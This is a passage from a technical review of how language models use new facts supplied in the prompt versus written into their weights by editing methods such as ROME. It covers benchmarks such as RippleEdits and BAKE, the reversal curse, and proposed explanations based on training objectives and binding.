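A multi-hop question indicates which facts to link, but most consequences of a fact come without that guidance. If Lena Hart turns out to have a half-brother, he has a half-sister, one of her parents has another child, and a biography that calls her an only child is wrong. On the main benchmark for consequences like these, models usually get more of them right when the new fact is in the prompt than when ROME writes it into the weights, but neither method is reliable. Some of the errors come from the benchmark itself, because an invented fact often doesn't determine what else would have to change.

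### One new sibling, six tests

Cohen and colleagues represent a model's knowledge as a set of (subject, relation, object) triples, and an edit as replacing the object of one triple. They call the further changes that the edit requires its ripple effect, and the number of those changes its severity. Because an edit can require a very large number of changes, their benchmark, RippleEdits, tests only facts within two steps of the edit's subject or object. In their running example, an edit gives the singer Prince an extra sibling, Nicholas Carminowe.

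| Criterion | Question after the edit | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Who is Nicholas Carminowe's sibling? | Prince |
| Composition, edited fact first | What do Prince's siblings do for a living? | Carminowe's profession now counts |
| Composition, edited fact last | Who are the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Carminowe is now one of them |
| Subject aliasing | Who are the siblings of Prince Roger Nelson? | Carminowe is now one of them |
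| Preservation | Which sibling does Prince have besides Carminowe? | Tyka Nelson, as before |
| Relation specificity | Who is Prince's mother? | The same woman as before |

Logical generalization depends on rules that relations obey. For example, the sibling relation is symmetric, so (Prince, sibling, Carminowe) implies (Carminowe, sibling, Prince). The composition tests are two-hop questions. When the edited fact is the first hop, the model must combine (s, r, o\*) with (o\*, r′, z) to infer (s, r∘r′, z), where r∘r′ is a combined relation such as "profession of sibling". When the edited fact is the second hop, the model starts from another subject, s′, and the answer is o\*. Aliasing only requires the model to treat two names as the same person.

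The questions come from Wikidata and cover 54 relations. For each relation r, the researchers wrote by hand a set D_r of other relations that depend on it, with a rule for working out each new value. Changing a person's mother, for instance, affects that person's siblings, aunts and uncles. Questions about relations in D_r test logical generalization, and questions about relations outside it test specificity, so the answer key depends on which relations the researchers included in D_r.

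The counts in the paper's table of the benchmark add up to 4,000 edits, so this report uses that figure rather than the 5,000 given in the abstract. Half of the edits (Recent) are facts that were added to Wikidata or changed there in the 250 days after July 2022. Another 1,000 (Random) concern entities ranging from obscure to well known, and the last 1,000 (Popular) concern subjects whose Wikipedia pages get many visits. The Recent edits are meant to be true. The others substitute a false object of the right type, for example by making London the capital of France or Ricciarda Cybo Malaspina the wife of Bill Gates.

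A question counts only if the model can state the edit afterwards and already knew the other facts the question relies on. With weight editing, 44% of LLaMA 7B's questions about Recent edits passed this filter, as did 87% of those about Popular edits. The filter runs separately for each method, so the prompt and ROME may have been tested on somewhat different sets of edits. The scoring is lenient, since an answer of up to 20 tokens counts as correct if it contains any name for the right object.

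### The prompt against ROME

The in-context version states the new fact in one sentence before the question, with no worked examples and no request to reason. For a new mother, the sentence takes the form "Imagine that X would have been the mother of Y". Whether this wording produces belief or only supposition is a separate question. Cohen and colleagues compared this method with ROME on LLaMA 7B and on GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion parameters. They could test GPT-3, which has 175 billion, only through the prompt because its weights were closed. They left GPT-2 and GPT-J out of the in-context results because at most 20% of the edits were testable on them.

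The scores below are percentages, averaged over the three subsets with equal weight.

| Criterion | LLaMA, ROME | LLaMA, prompt | GPT-NeoX, ROME | GPT-NeoX, prompt | GPT-3, prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | 31 | 63 | 42 | 55 | 44 |
| Composition, edited fact first | 40 | 78 | 44 | 70 | 90 |
| Composition, edited fact last | 39 | 78 | 56 | 53 | 82 |
| Subject aliasing | 97 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
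| Preservation | 72 | 100 | 76 | 100 | 100 |
| Relation specificity | 40 | 75 | 61 | 72 | 86 |
| All six | 53 | 82 | 63 | 75 | 84 |

Giving the fact in the prompt beats ROME by 29 points on LLaMA and by 12 on GPT-NeoX. On LLaMA, the lead is small only on aliasing, where ROME scored 97% and left little room for improvement. The lead on GPT-NeoX is less reliable because about a third of it comes from preservation, and nearly all of that third comes from the Random subset, where ROME scored 30.8% and the prompt 100%. That subset has fewer than one preservation question for every two edits.

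GPT-NeoX also provides the clearest exceptions. On Recent edits, when the edited fact came first, it correctly answered 54.3% of the composition questions after editing with ROME, against 29.0% with the fact in the prompt. ROME also scored slightly higher on that subset overall. When the edited fact came last, ROME scored higher on all three subsets, though by only 1.5 points on two of them. These results are evidence against the claim that a fact in the prompt always combines better with other facts, and Cohen and colleagues don't explain them.

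GPT-3 is a different kind of exception. With the fact in the prompt, it answered between 83% and 100% of the composition questions in which the edited fact came first, but its logical generalization scores were only 33.3% on Recent edits, 69.0% on Random and 31.0% on Popular. LLaMA, a twenty-fifth of its size, did better on all three. So GPT-3 could follow steps that the question spelled out, but it often failed to infer a consequence when the question didn't give the steps, much as the models in ImplicitHop could handle chains but not graphs.

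Zhong, Lu and colleagues report 85.1% and 37.4% for Llama 2 on these composition questions. Cohen and colleagues had already published the same two figures for the original LLaMA on Popular edits, so the two papers probably report the same result rather than independent ones.

Holistic integration also requires specificity, meaning that the model still answers questions about unaffected facts correctly, and neither method fully achieved this. After ROME edited a fact about a popular subject, LLaMA correctly answered only 20.6% of questions about that subject's other, unaffected facts, all of which it had answered correctly before. With the new fact in the prompt instead, it answered 78.0% correctly. This is far better, but adding an unrelated sentence still made the model miss about one in five questions.

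Logical generalization also depends on how popular the subject of the edit is. GPT-J edited with ROME scored 53.8% on Random edits and 5.5% on Popular ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest that edits to famous people are more severe because the model knows many more facts that depend on them.

### Abstentions and wrong answers

Answers scored as wrong can reflect very different behaviour. Cohen and colleagues sorted 200 failures for each combination of method and model into three groups: the model gave the old answer, declined to answer (for example, with "unknown" or "a mystery"), or produced a wrong object or unrelated text.

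With the fact in the prompt, LLaMA abstained in 71% of its failures and GPT-NeoX in 65%. After ROME, abstention was still the most common kind of failure, at 45% and 40%, but the old answer and other wrong answers together were more common. LLaMA gave the old answer in 20.5% of its failures after ROME, compared with 11% with the prompt. GPT-2, by contrast, abstained slightly less often with the prompt than after ROME, and gave the old answer slightly more often.

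Revising a belief requires giving up what no longer holds and working out what replaces it. A model that answers "unknown" may have done the first without the second, which would make its failures less bad than the scores suggest. Or the model may answer "a mystery" simply because "Imagine that" sounds like the start of a story, where such a phrase is likely to follow. GPT-3's low scores on logical generalization are similarly ambiguous. In 100 of its answers to those questions, it abstained 49 times, while LLaMA abstained in 28 of 100.

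### Results on newer models

The models in those experiments date from 2019 to 2023. Later work suggests that the prompt's advantage over editing depends heavily on the model. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2024) report in *RIPPLECOT* that the "Imagine that" prompt scored only 26.1% on RippleEdits with GPT-J, against 48.4% for ROME. With Vicuna-7B, a version of LLaMA tuned on conversations, the prompt scored 82.0% and ROME 68.7%. The GPT-J comparison is shaky, because its figures for ROME and MEMIT are identical to the averages Cohen and colleagues had published for Popular edits, and a new in-context run may not have used the same filter. Still, the prompt's low score is consistent with the trouble Cohen and colleagues had finding any testable in-context edits on GPT-J.

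Zhao and colleagues then put five worked examples before the question, each with a new fact, a question, the reasoning and an answer. This raised GPT-J's score from 26.1% to 47.5% and Vicuna's from 82.0% to 89.8%. Adding only the instruction "Think step by step" raised GPT-J's score to 30.2% but lowered Vicuna's to 43.2%.

Using a newer model has not by itself improved inferences from facts edited into the weights. In *ChainEdit*, Dong, Shen and colleagues (2025) edited Llama 3 8B and the much smaller Qwen2.5 1.5B with MEMIT, a variant of MEMIT and two kinds of fine-tuning. In every case, the model could repeat close to 100% of the edits, but logical generalization was between 17% and 24%, with little difference between the two models.

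Some of these failures may occur because the models lack other facts they need. RippleEdits takes those facts from Wikidata, so a model that places a university in a different city will be marked wrong on the location of its graduates, however well it reasons. Dong and colleagues therefore removed every question whose intermediate facts the model couldn't supply, but for Llama 3 with the MEMIT variant, this raised logical generalization only from 19.3% to 19.5%. When they instead stated the intermediate facts in the prompt, the composition score rose from 33.2% to 68.4%, but logical generalization reached only 33.1%. The composition score overstates how well the model reasons, because a supplied fact such as "Carminowe is a landowner" already contains the answer to a question about professions.

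ChainEdit works out the consequences of an edit in advance. It mines Wikidata for rules, such as that a person's mother is the spouse of their father, and prompts the language model to check whether each rule generally holds. Suppose, to use the paper's names, that an edit makes Carol the father of Alice. The system prompts the model for Carol's spouse, gets "Mary", and then edits in both Carol as Alice's father and Mary as her mother. With ChainEdit, logical generalization rose to between 56% and 66%.

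That is useful for keeping a model current, but the system, not the model, draws the inference and writes the conclusion into the weights. The model is like the spreadsheet whose maker had foreseen the right cells. The method also shows how odd the original failure is. When asked directly, the model answers that the rule holds, that Carol is Alice's father and that Mary is Carol's spouse, yet it may still name Alice's old mother. Stich's speaker is in much the same position with her stored rule of grammar.

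Edits also still damage other facts. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested five weight-editing methods on GPT-J. On average, 62.5% of the facts that should have changed with an edit did so, but the edit also corrupted 64.7% of those that should have stayed the same. AlphaEdit, which is designed to protect earlier knowledge, made more of the necessary changes than ROME (66.8% against 60.5%) but also corrupted more of the facts that should have stayed the same (71.2% against 65.9%). One proposed explanation for these uneven effects is gradient similarity, a measure of how much training on one fact also changes the model's response to another.

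Huang and colleagues' method works out the changes to a fact and its neighbouring facts together, and rejects edits that seem likely to go wrong. On Llama 3 8B it scored 72.1% on logical generalization and 72.4% on relation specificity. These figures aren't comparable with the 17–24% above, because every method in their main experiment, including the older ones, also edited in the neighbouring facts.

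Neither of these studies tested models with the new fact in the prompt, and the largest model they used has eight billion parameters. ImplicitHop tested large recent models with facts in the prompt, but not on logical generalization.

### Which consequences ought to follow?

All these scores assume that someone knows the right answer, but Cohen and colleagues set two requirements for Prince's mother that a model can't both satisfy. In their list of criteria, they use her to illustrate specificity, since a new sibling shouldn't change who she is. But their description of how they built the questions includes the rule that if Carminowe is Prince's sibling and Carminowe's mother is z, then z should be Prince's mother.

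If an edit makes two people with different parents siblings, some fact about their parents must also change, and the edit doesn't determine which. In an example from Dong and colleagues, Alice and Carol become siblings, perhaps because Carol's father adopted Alice, or perhaps because Alice's father adopted Carol. Each explanation is consistent, but both can't be true. Alice and Carol could also share only a mother. Keeping every old fact that the edit doesn't contradict doesn't settle the matter, because the edit is compatible with Alice's parentage or Carol's, but not with both together. *EVEDIT* (2024) contains a theorem along these lines, called the Max-Anchor Fallacy, about counterfactual edits whose effects reach beyond the edited fact.

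Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, trace the difficulty to belief revision, a problem for which philosophers have found no general solution in decades of work. Suppose a reliable source says that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. Both might be American, both Canadian, or both something else. The philosopher David Lewis proposed judging such cases by the possible world most similar to the actual one, but for many edits nobody can say which world that is. If the British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street, the new home could be any of many houses in London. If the moon is made of cheese, it is unclear whether the Apollo astronauts brought back cheese and told the public it was rock.

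Even an ordinary fact can support different conclusions, depending on what someone already believes. For example, whether a green apple is evidence that all ravens are black depends on how many unseen objects one thinks there are. If every raven seen so far is black and the only unseen object turns out to be an apple, then all ravens are black. Hase and colleagues infer that nobody can judge an edited model's conclusions without knowing its background beliefs, and they knew of no earlier editing study that had checked them. Edits also come without a source or surrounding conversation. "The Space Needle is in London" could mean that the tower was moved, that London has a replica, or that someone made a mistake, and each possibility has different consequences.

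Benchmarks deal with this by stipulating the correct answer. *From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution* (2026) instructs its automatic grader to treat the reference answers as "authoritative for this task" and not to dispute them with real-world knowledge. This makes scoring consistent, but other answers may still be reasonable.

This has a limited effect on the comparison between prompts and weights, because both methods are scored against the same answer key. A questionable key lowers both scores without obviously favouring either. The Recent edits also largely avoid the problem, since they describe the actual world. On those edits, prompting scored 59.6% on logical generalization to ROME's 16.7% with LLaMA, and 48.3% to 27.2% with GPT-NeoX. The problem does make it unsafe to read a score as the share of warranted conclusions that the model drew. Some of GPT-3's abstentions may even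 have been correct. A careful person who was asked to imagine that Prince had another sibling, and then asked who his sibling's father is, might also say that it's unknown.

### An edited model beside a Bayesian reasoner

Hase and colleagues built a dataset for which the right response to an edit can be calculated. They drew 100,000 facts from Wikidata and used them to generate a training text of 204 million tokens. It consists of simple sentences such as "Arthur Green occupation architect", some of them joined by "and" or "or", negated, or marked true or false. Five relations depend on five others; for example, where a person studied makes some occupations more likely. The text is noisy and sometimes gives the same person different schools. The researchers trained a language model of 83 million parameters from scratch on this text, and it memorised over 90% of the facts.

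The standard of comparison is a Bayesian model of the same text. It counts sentences. If n_o sentences give object o for a subject s and relation r, its probability for o is

P(o | s, r) = (1 + n_o) / Σ (1 + n_o′)

where the sum runs over all possible objects o′, and the 1 stands for an imaginary first observation of each. For a dependent fact d, such as an occupation, it averages over the possible values u of the fact it depends on:

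P(d | s) = Σ P(d | u) · P(u | s)

Suppose that Lena Hart studied either at a conservatoire, where 80% of graduates become musicians, or at a law school, where 5% do. If we are 90% confident that she went to the conservatoire, the probability that she is a musician is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.05, or about 73%. If strong evidence for the law school lowers that confidence to 5%, the probability falls to about 9%. The evidence doesn't establish whether she is a musician, but these probabilities determine exactly how much the belief about her occupation should change.

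Hase and colleagues edited the Bayesian model by adding 1,000 observations of the new fact, or the smallest number that brought its probability to 95%. They edited the same fact into the language model with LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning that here adds a very small trainable change to certain weight matrices. They ran 5,000 such edits.

The language model learned the edited sentences perfectly, and the edits barely affected facts about other subjects. But in the cases where the Bayesian model changed its answer to the dependent question, the language model's agreement with it fell from 97% before the edit to 1% after. The average gap between the two models' probabilities for these dependent facts grew from 0.34 to 0.59. In one example, the edit changed where Grace Stone Coates studied, which should have changed her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician, but the language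 model didn't make that change. It also didn't learn to assign a high probability to "true" after the edited sentence.

The drop from 97% to 1% probably happened because the right answer changed and the model kept giving its old one, not because the edit destroyed what the model knew. That failure to update would be the isolation that Stich describes. The results for "and", "or" and "not" are less informative, because errors there were about as large before the edits as after. Hase and colleagues say that the model seems never to have learned what these words mean.

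The 1% also has a possible explanation. A model can memorise each person's school and occupation without learning that one predicts the other. If this model did that, it lacked the premise it needed to infer the new occupation from the new school, and its failure is little evidence of how well it combines the edited fact with beliefs it does have. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that their model is small and that a larger one might do better. They also tested only changes to the weights, so their results don't show whether a model would meet their exact standard when given facts in the prompt.

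## Can a new fact be used in reverse?

A reversal question names the object of the new fact and asks for the subject, whereas nearly all the questions so far have named the subject and asked what follows from the fact. In the experiments below, models usually answer reversal questions correctly when the fact is in the prompt, though less often when it contradicts something they already know. When the fact is in the weights, they almost always fail, unless the training text also stated the fact in the reverse order.

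### What counts as a reversal

The literature uses one word for tasks of unequal difficulty.

| Task | Fact as given | Question in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Restating an identity | Daphne Barrington is the director of "A Journey Through Time". | Who is the director of "A Journey Through Time"? |
| Using a converse relation | Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer. | Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son? |
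| Finding one subject among many | Lena Hart is a citizen of Japan. | Who is a citizen of Japan? |

Restating an identity in reverse requires only the symmetry of "is" (if a = b, then b = a). Stating a converse relation requires further knowledge, for example that if one thing is heavier than another, the other is lighter. In symbols, the model must get from (s, r, o) to (o, r⁻¹, s), where r⁻¹ is the converse of r. When many subjects fit the reversed question, researchers either ask the model to confirm a particular pair or describe the subject more fully. A fuller description, such as "the cellist who gave up Canadian citizenship for Japanese", also tests whether the model can combine several facts about Hart.

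### The experiment with invented celebrities

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named this failure in *The Reversal Curse*. They had GPT-4 invent names and descriptions, each description meant to fit only one person, and paired them at random. Thirty pairs always appeared with the name first and thirty with the description first. Another thirty appeared in both orders, in separate documents, to help the model learn that such sentences can be reversed. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on 3,600 documents, which included 30 paraphrases of each fact in each order used.

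After training on facts that put the description first, the largest version, with 175 billion parameters, gave the right name from the description 96.7% of the time, but the right description from the name only 0.1% of the time. For facts that put the name first, it gave the right description from the name 50.0% of the time (a long description is harder to reproduce exactly than a name) and the right name from the description 0.0% of the time.

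A score of zero doesn't rule out some learning, because training could have made the right name more likely without making it the top answer. Berglund and colleagues therefore compared the probability of the right name with that of a random name from the training data. They found no significant difference in any of 12 training runs, three for each of four sizes of GPT-3. In 11 of the runs, the right name was on average slightly less likely than the random one. A small version trained on 40,000 documents, with more facts and more paraphrases, also scored zero.

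When the facts were in the prompt, models of all four sizes reversed between 96.67% and 100% of them. This was an easy test. The prompt gave three worked examples and then stated the relevant fact just before the question, so a model could have passed by copying the nearest name.

The same paper's evidence about real people is more tentative. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When given the parent, it named the child in only 33% of those pairs, even though one correct answer in ten attempts counted as a success. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order appeared in the training text, and GPT-4's later training may have made it reluctant to identify private individuals. However, Llama models without that later training showed the same asymmetry. People also find it harder to recall things backwards, but Berglund and colleagues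 knew of no human effect as strong as the one in their fine-tuned models.

### Targeted edits from the other side

Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing*, built a benchmark called BAKE to test whether models can use targeted edits in reverse. For example, one edit changes the country whose capital is Paris from France to England. When asked "What is the capital of England?", the edited model should then answer Paris instead of London. In general, after an edit (s, r, o → o\*), the model should be able to infer (o\*, r⁻¹, s).

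The benchmark has two scores. The reverse-QA score is the share of edits for which the model's top answer to the reverse question is the subject of the edited fact. The reverse-judgement score is the share for which the model answers "yes" to a question such as whether the capital of England is Paris. Xu and colleagues kept only edits where the unedited model gave the old answer, so both scores start at zero. They used both scores for 4,694 edits to relations whose reverse has one answer. For 3,184 edits to relations where several subjects can share one object, such as books by Kafka, they used only the judgement score.

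These percentages are for Llama 3 8B. The in-context method, IKE, puts the new fact in the prompt along with worked examples retrieved for their similarity.

| Method | Repeats the edit | Reverse question | Reverse judgement, one subject fits | Reverse judgement, several fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 98.69 | 0.24 | 34.86 | 44.66 |
| MEMIT | 97.72 | 0.19 | 28.88 | 34.92 |
| AlphaEdit | 98.45 | 0.88 | 30.24 | 40.54 |
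| Fine-tuning one layer | 96.41 | 0.26 | 9.37 | 13.35 |
| IKE | 97.99 | 51.78 | 76.83 | 73.98 |

The judgement scores probably overstate how well the targeted edits work. The question already contains both "Paris" and "England", so the model doesn't have to recall either name, and the right answer is always "yes". An edit that only made the model more likely to agree when the two names appear together would also score well. A targeted edit is also keyed to its subject, which appears in the judgement question but not in the open one.

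BAKE is harder than the celebrity experiment in one respect, because each edit leaves an older fact in place. The model still stores London as the capital of England, so it might have learned the reverse of the edit too weakly to displace London. Xu and colleagues checked this by measuring the probability of the desired answer before and after editing. Most weight-editing methods left that probability unchanged or lowered it, while IKE raised it. So competition from the old answer can't be the main reason targeted edits fail in reverse.

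The model's existing answer may well be the main reason that IKE fails about half the time. In a sample of 1,000 reverse questions, most of its errors were the old answer. For example, when the prompt stated that Hoagy Carmichael wrote "Tainted Love", the model still named Ed Cobb as the writer. An invented film has no earlier director for the model to name, which would explain why a GPT-3 model with 350 million parameters could reverse almost every fact in its prompt when Llama 3 couldn't. Hart's case is closer to BAKE in this respect, since the model already identifies her as Canadian.

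Xu and colleagues also gave the worked examples to models that they had already edited with ROME or MEMIT. The reverse scores rose considerably but stayed below IKE's on an unedited model. The researchers suspect that the edits had damaged the models' ability to use the prompt. The gap is still large on newer models such as Qwen 3 8B, where ROME scored 0.26% on the reverse question and IKE scored 48.17%.

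### The same text in the prompt and in the weights

A fair comparison would give a model the same text in the prompt and through fine-tuning, with enough text that copying the nearest name wouldn't work. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) did this with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. They either fine-tuned the model on a set of documents or put the whole set into the prompt. For the largest sets, which repeated many facts, they put only a random eighth into the prompt. They then compared the probabilities the model gave to several possible answers without showing it the options, so it had to answer directly.

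On reversed questions about the invented celebrities, the model was almost always right with the documents in the prompt and almost always wrong after fine-tuning. Guessing among the four possible names would have done better, with about a quarter of answers correct. The fine-tuned model always preferred names it had learned to produce in training, whatever the question described, so its low score reflects that preference as well as a failure to infer the reversed fact.

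The prompt's advantage was smaller for a hundred comparisons between invented things, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon". The model had to choose whether glon are more or less dangerous than femp, which tests a converse relation rather than an identity. The unfamiliar words also seem to matter, because accuracy with facts in the prompt dropped considerably when the researchers replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense.

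The gap was larger for syllogisms. From "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon", the model had to pick "All troff are yomp" from six possible statements about troff and yomp. It did much better with the premises in the prompt than after fine-tuning on 69 such pairs of premises, which gave results somewhat above chance. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that word association may be enough for some forms of syllogism, because a model that has learned to follow X with Y and Y with Z may also link X with Z. That shortcut gives wrong answers for most other forms.

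Unlike these isolated facts, most real facts belong to a larger body of knowledge. The researchers therefore built a hierarchy of 110 categories of animals and objects, modelled on the real world but with nonsense names, and described it in 2,200 short articles. For example, gruds (dogs) are abmes (mammals) and abmes are rony (warm-blooded), so gruds are rony.

Fine-tuning alone did generalise to some reversals here, which qualifies the earlier finding of complete failure. If the articles say that birds include eagles, and also that eagles have wings, the model has a second way to get from eagles to birds. The result suggests that a fact is easier to reverse when the training text connects it to many others than when it stands alone, like a sentence about a fictional film director. Putting the facts in the prompt still gave better results on reversals and syllogisms, and slightly better results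 even on simple rewordings.

The hardest questions concerned held-out categories. The training text gave only the parent category of each, and the model had to infer everything else that followed. This is much as a new fact has to be used in practice, and putting the text in the prompt worked hardly better than fine-tuning. Part of the reason may be that the random eighth of the articles in the prompt sometimes left out the one sentence about a category, which the model could not have inferred. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that a model can freely combine the facts in its prompt.

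Model size also mattered. On some kinds of question, including syllogisms, the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B did worse with the text in its prompt than after fine-tuning on it. GPT-J's poor results with the "Imagine that" prompt on RippleEdits fit this pattern. Lampinen and colleagues tested only Gemini models, and none that reason at length before answering.

### Drawing the inferences before training

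A model that can draw inferences from facts in its prompt can write them out before fine-tuning, and they can then be used as training data along with the original facts. Lampinen and colleagues did this in two ways. In the local version, a language model rewrote each sentence separately, following examples that included a reversal, such as turning "trillips are taller than zax" into "zax are shorter than trillips". In the global version, the model had the entire training set in its prompt and wrote out what it could infer by linking one document to the rest.

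Fine-tuning on the enlarged text brought accuracy on the celebrities close to what the model achieved with the facts in the prompt. On the nonsense comparisons, the syllogisms and much of the hierarchy, it matched or exceeded that accuracy. It also helped the smaller model and improved answers to reworded questions that involved no reversal. Splitting the enlarged documents into single sentences helped further. The researchers think this is because a fact is easy to predict when the document has already stated it, so the model learns little from the second statement.

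This is probably the most useful result in the work on reversal for anyone who has to keep a model current. The additional text only stated consequences of existing information about the invented world. The result may also help explain why synthetic documents might work better than a bare statement of the fact.

It is weaker evidence of integration because, as with ChainEdit, the inference happened before anyone asked the question. The method also covers only conclusions that some prompt elicited, so it would miss those nobody thought to prompt for, such as the colour of a museum door inferred from Lena Hart's citizenship.

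### Recognising a name without being able to recall it

Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, repeated the celebrity experiment on six chat models with 7 to 13 billion parameters and added a multiple-choice test. After training on facts that put the name first, the models gave the right name for a description 0.3–3.9% of the time. When the question listed four names, they chose the right one 64.8–78.3% of the time.

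The list lets the model work in the direction it learned, by taking each name in turn, recalling the description, and checking it against the question. When Lin and colleagues asked four of the models to write down the most relevant fact before choosing, the fact began with a name in 82–97% of cases. In Lampinen and colleagues' test, the model couldn't see the options, so it couldn't work this way, which helps explain why fine-tuning did so badly there.

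When models learned facts with the description before the name, they could supply the name in 85–94% of open questions, but they did little or no better than guessing when they had to choose it from four options. Their written answers suggest that they tried to recall each person's description from the name, the reverse of the order they had been trained on. One model wrote, wrongly, that Xavier Pendleton had composed "Abyssal Melodies", and then chose him over the right answer, Uriah Hawthorne, whom it could have named without the list.

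Lin and colleagues take all this as evidence of a problem with recall, not of a failure to understand that "A is B" and "B is A" are equivalent. In Stich's terms, the model's access to the fact depends on how the question is asked. Someone who can't recall an actor's name may recognise it at once in a list, and few would say that this person had no belief about who was in the film. A failed reversal is therefore weaker evidence of isolation than a failure to draw a conclusion when the model has everything it needs in view.

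The prompt therefore also has an advantage in these tests that has little to do with inference. The sentence "Lena Hart is now a citizen of Japan" gives the model her name, from which it can recall in the usual direction that she is a cellist and used to be Canadian. That is most of what the question about the cellist requires. After an edit to the weights, the prompt contains only the question, which doesn't name her.

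### Is the training objective to blame?

One explanation starts from what language models learn to predict. Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *The Factorization Curse*, illustrate it with a text of two tokens, x₁ followed by x₂. Its probability can be written in two ways:

p(x₁, x₂) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) = p(x₂) · p(x₁ | x₂)

The two products are equal, but a model trained from left to right learns only the terms of the first. It can learn to predict "Japan" after "Lena Hart" very well without learning anything about predicting "Lena Hart" after "Japan". Berglund and colleagues had sketched a similar explanation, in which each update depends only on predicting B from A, so training does not reward storing information about A with B.

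Kitouni and colleagues tested whether models could recall invented pairs of keys and values in both directions, with each key and value several tokens long. Ordinary training gave 100% accuracy from key to value and 0% from value to key. They then trained a model to fill in hidden tokens from the visible ones, varying the share of hidden tokens at random, and it scored 100% in both directions. Hiding a fixed share of the tokens didn't work, and neither did adding copies of the text with all the tokens in reverse order. Reversing every token also reverses the tokens within each key, so the model never practises producing a key in its normal order after seeing the value. Reversing the text while keeping each key and value intact worked.

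The benefit shrank as the text became more realistic. With synthetic biographies, the random-masking model could give a person's full name from their birth date 68% of the time, against 0% for ordinary training. On questions drawn from Wikipedia, it scored 7.9% in reverse, against 4.3% for an ordinary model of the same size, which did better in the forward direction (14% against 11%). Training in reverse also risks making a model confuse the direction of a relationship, since Alice may like Bob without Bob liking Alice. One variant, which kept names intact but didn't mark the reversed sentences as reversed, made this mistake 44% of the time.

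### Or does the model fail to bind a name to one person?

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, found that left-to-right training doesn't always produce the curse. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on invented facts, with each person and each relation represented by a single learnable vector. The models saw both directions of the facts about one group of people and one direction for another group, and had to supply the missing direction. The models' mean reciprocal rank, which would be 1 if the right answer always came first, peaked between 0.81 and 0.98 during training. Reporting the peak somewhat overstates how well they did. When the researchers gave each person an ordinary two-token name, accuracy was 0.0%.

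They attribute the difference to binding, the process of combining scattered information into a representation of one thing. One suspected fault is inconsistency. A transformer represents Mary Stone in its lower layers when it reads her name and in its upper layers when it is about to produce it, and nothing ensures that the two representations count as the same person. The other is entanglement, where learning about one person alters what the model stores about another with a similar name. For two representations a and b, a training step changes a by

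Δa = −η‖α‖² · ∂L/∂a − η(α·β) · ∂L/∂b

where L is the model's error, η is the step size, and α and β are the patterns of activation that the two names produce. The first term is the correction that a needs. The second is a correction meant for b, and it disappears only if the two patterns don't overlap.

Wang and Sun tested the first idea by training a model to predict an internal representation of the answer instead of its words, which forces the two representations of a person to agree. This model could reverse facts, but it did worse as they added layers or let more people share a first or last name, as expected from entanglement. Adding a memory layer that keeps people separate improved the results. The same layer did not help an ordinary transformer, so inconsistency appears to be the more basic problem.

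The repaired model is also a rare case in which facts in the weights outperformed facts in the prompt. On arithmetic puzzles that each involved between about 400 and 6,500 facts, it beat o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the facts in the prompt and could reason at length. Unlike the other two, it was built for such puzzles, but the result suggests that storing facts in weights need not isolate them from one another. Wang and Sun acknowledge that their solution depends on knowing in advance where the model represents each person, and that the memory layer would interfere if one thing had two names.

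Neither explanation is sufficient by itself. Left-to-right prediction doesn't always cause the curse, since the models with one vector per person avoided it. Nor does binding always need a special architecture, because a change of training objective was enough to solve Kitouni and colleagues' task, where the keys and values were also several tokens long. Perhaps practice at predicting in every direction helps a model to bind, since the internal representations in their random-masking model were more orderly than those in the ordinary one.

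*Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that recent analyses still find reversal failures in diffusion language models, even though these models learn to fill in hidden tokens anywhere in a text. This suggests that the training objective isn't the only cause. Other proposed causes include names broken into fragments, lopsided training data, and forward and reverse questions that share too little of the model's internal representation. The first and third are close to what Wang and Sun describe, whose evidence comes from small models trained from scratch on synthetic facts. The work of 2025 and 2026 has established that transformers can learn to reverse stored facts and that processing text in both directions doesn't fully prevent reversal failures. It hasn't established how much each cause contributes when someone fine-tunes a large pretrained model on a sentence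 about Lena Hart.

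## Why do facts written into weights fail to combine, and can this be repaired?

A targeted edit links a new fact only to its subject's name, at one depth in the network. Many questions that depend on the fact don't contain that name, or require the fact at a different depth. Fine-tuning can change every layer, but it mostly teaches the model which word to produce, which isn't enough for a further step of inference. Newer methods fix much of this problem for two-hop questions, which suggests that it comes more from how researchers write facts into weights than from the weights themselves.

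### How ROME writes a fact

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) is the easiest targeted edit to follow from start to finish. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, began by looking for the place where a model retrieves a fact. At each layer, a transformer represents each token by a long list of numbers, its hidden state. Every layer adds two terms to that state:

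h_i^(l) = h_i^(l−1) + a_i^(l) + m_i^(l)

Here i is the token's position and l is the layer. The attention term a brings in information from earlier tokens. The term m comes from a feed-forward block, which works on one token at a time.

To find which hidden states mattered, the researchers ran the model three times on sentences such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". The first run was normal and gave "Seattle". In the second, they added random noise to the representation of "Space Needle", which usually made the answer wrong. In the third, they kept the noise but restored a single hidden state to its value from the first run. If "Seattle" became more likely again, that state carried information the model needed. Over 1,000 statements in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 points on average. Restoring one state at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's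 name, recovered 8.7 of those points. The feed-forward blocks there accounted for far more of the effect than attention did.

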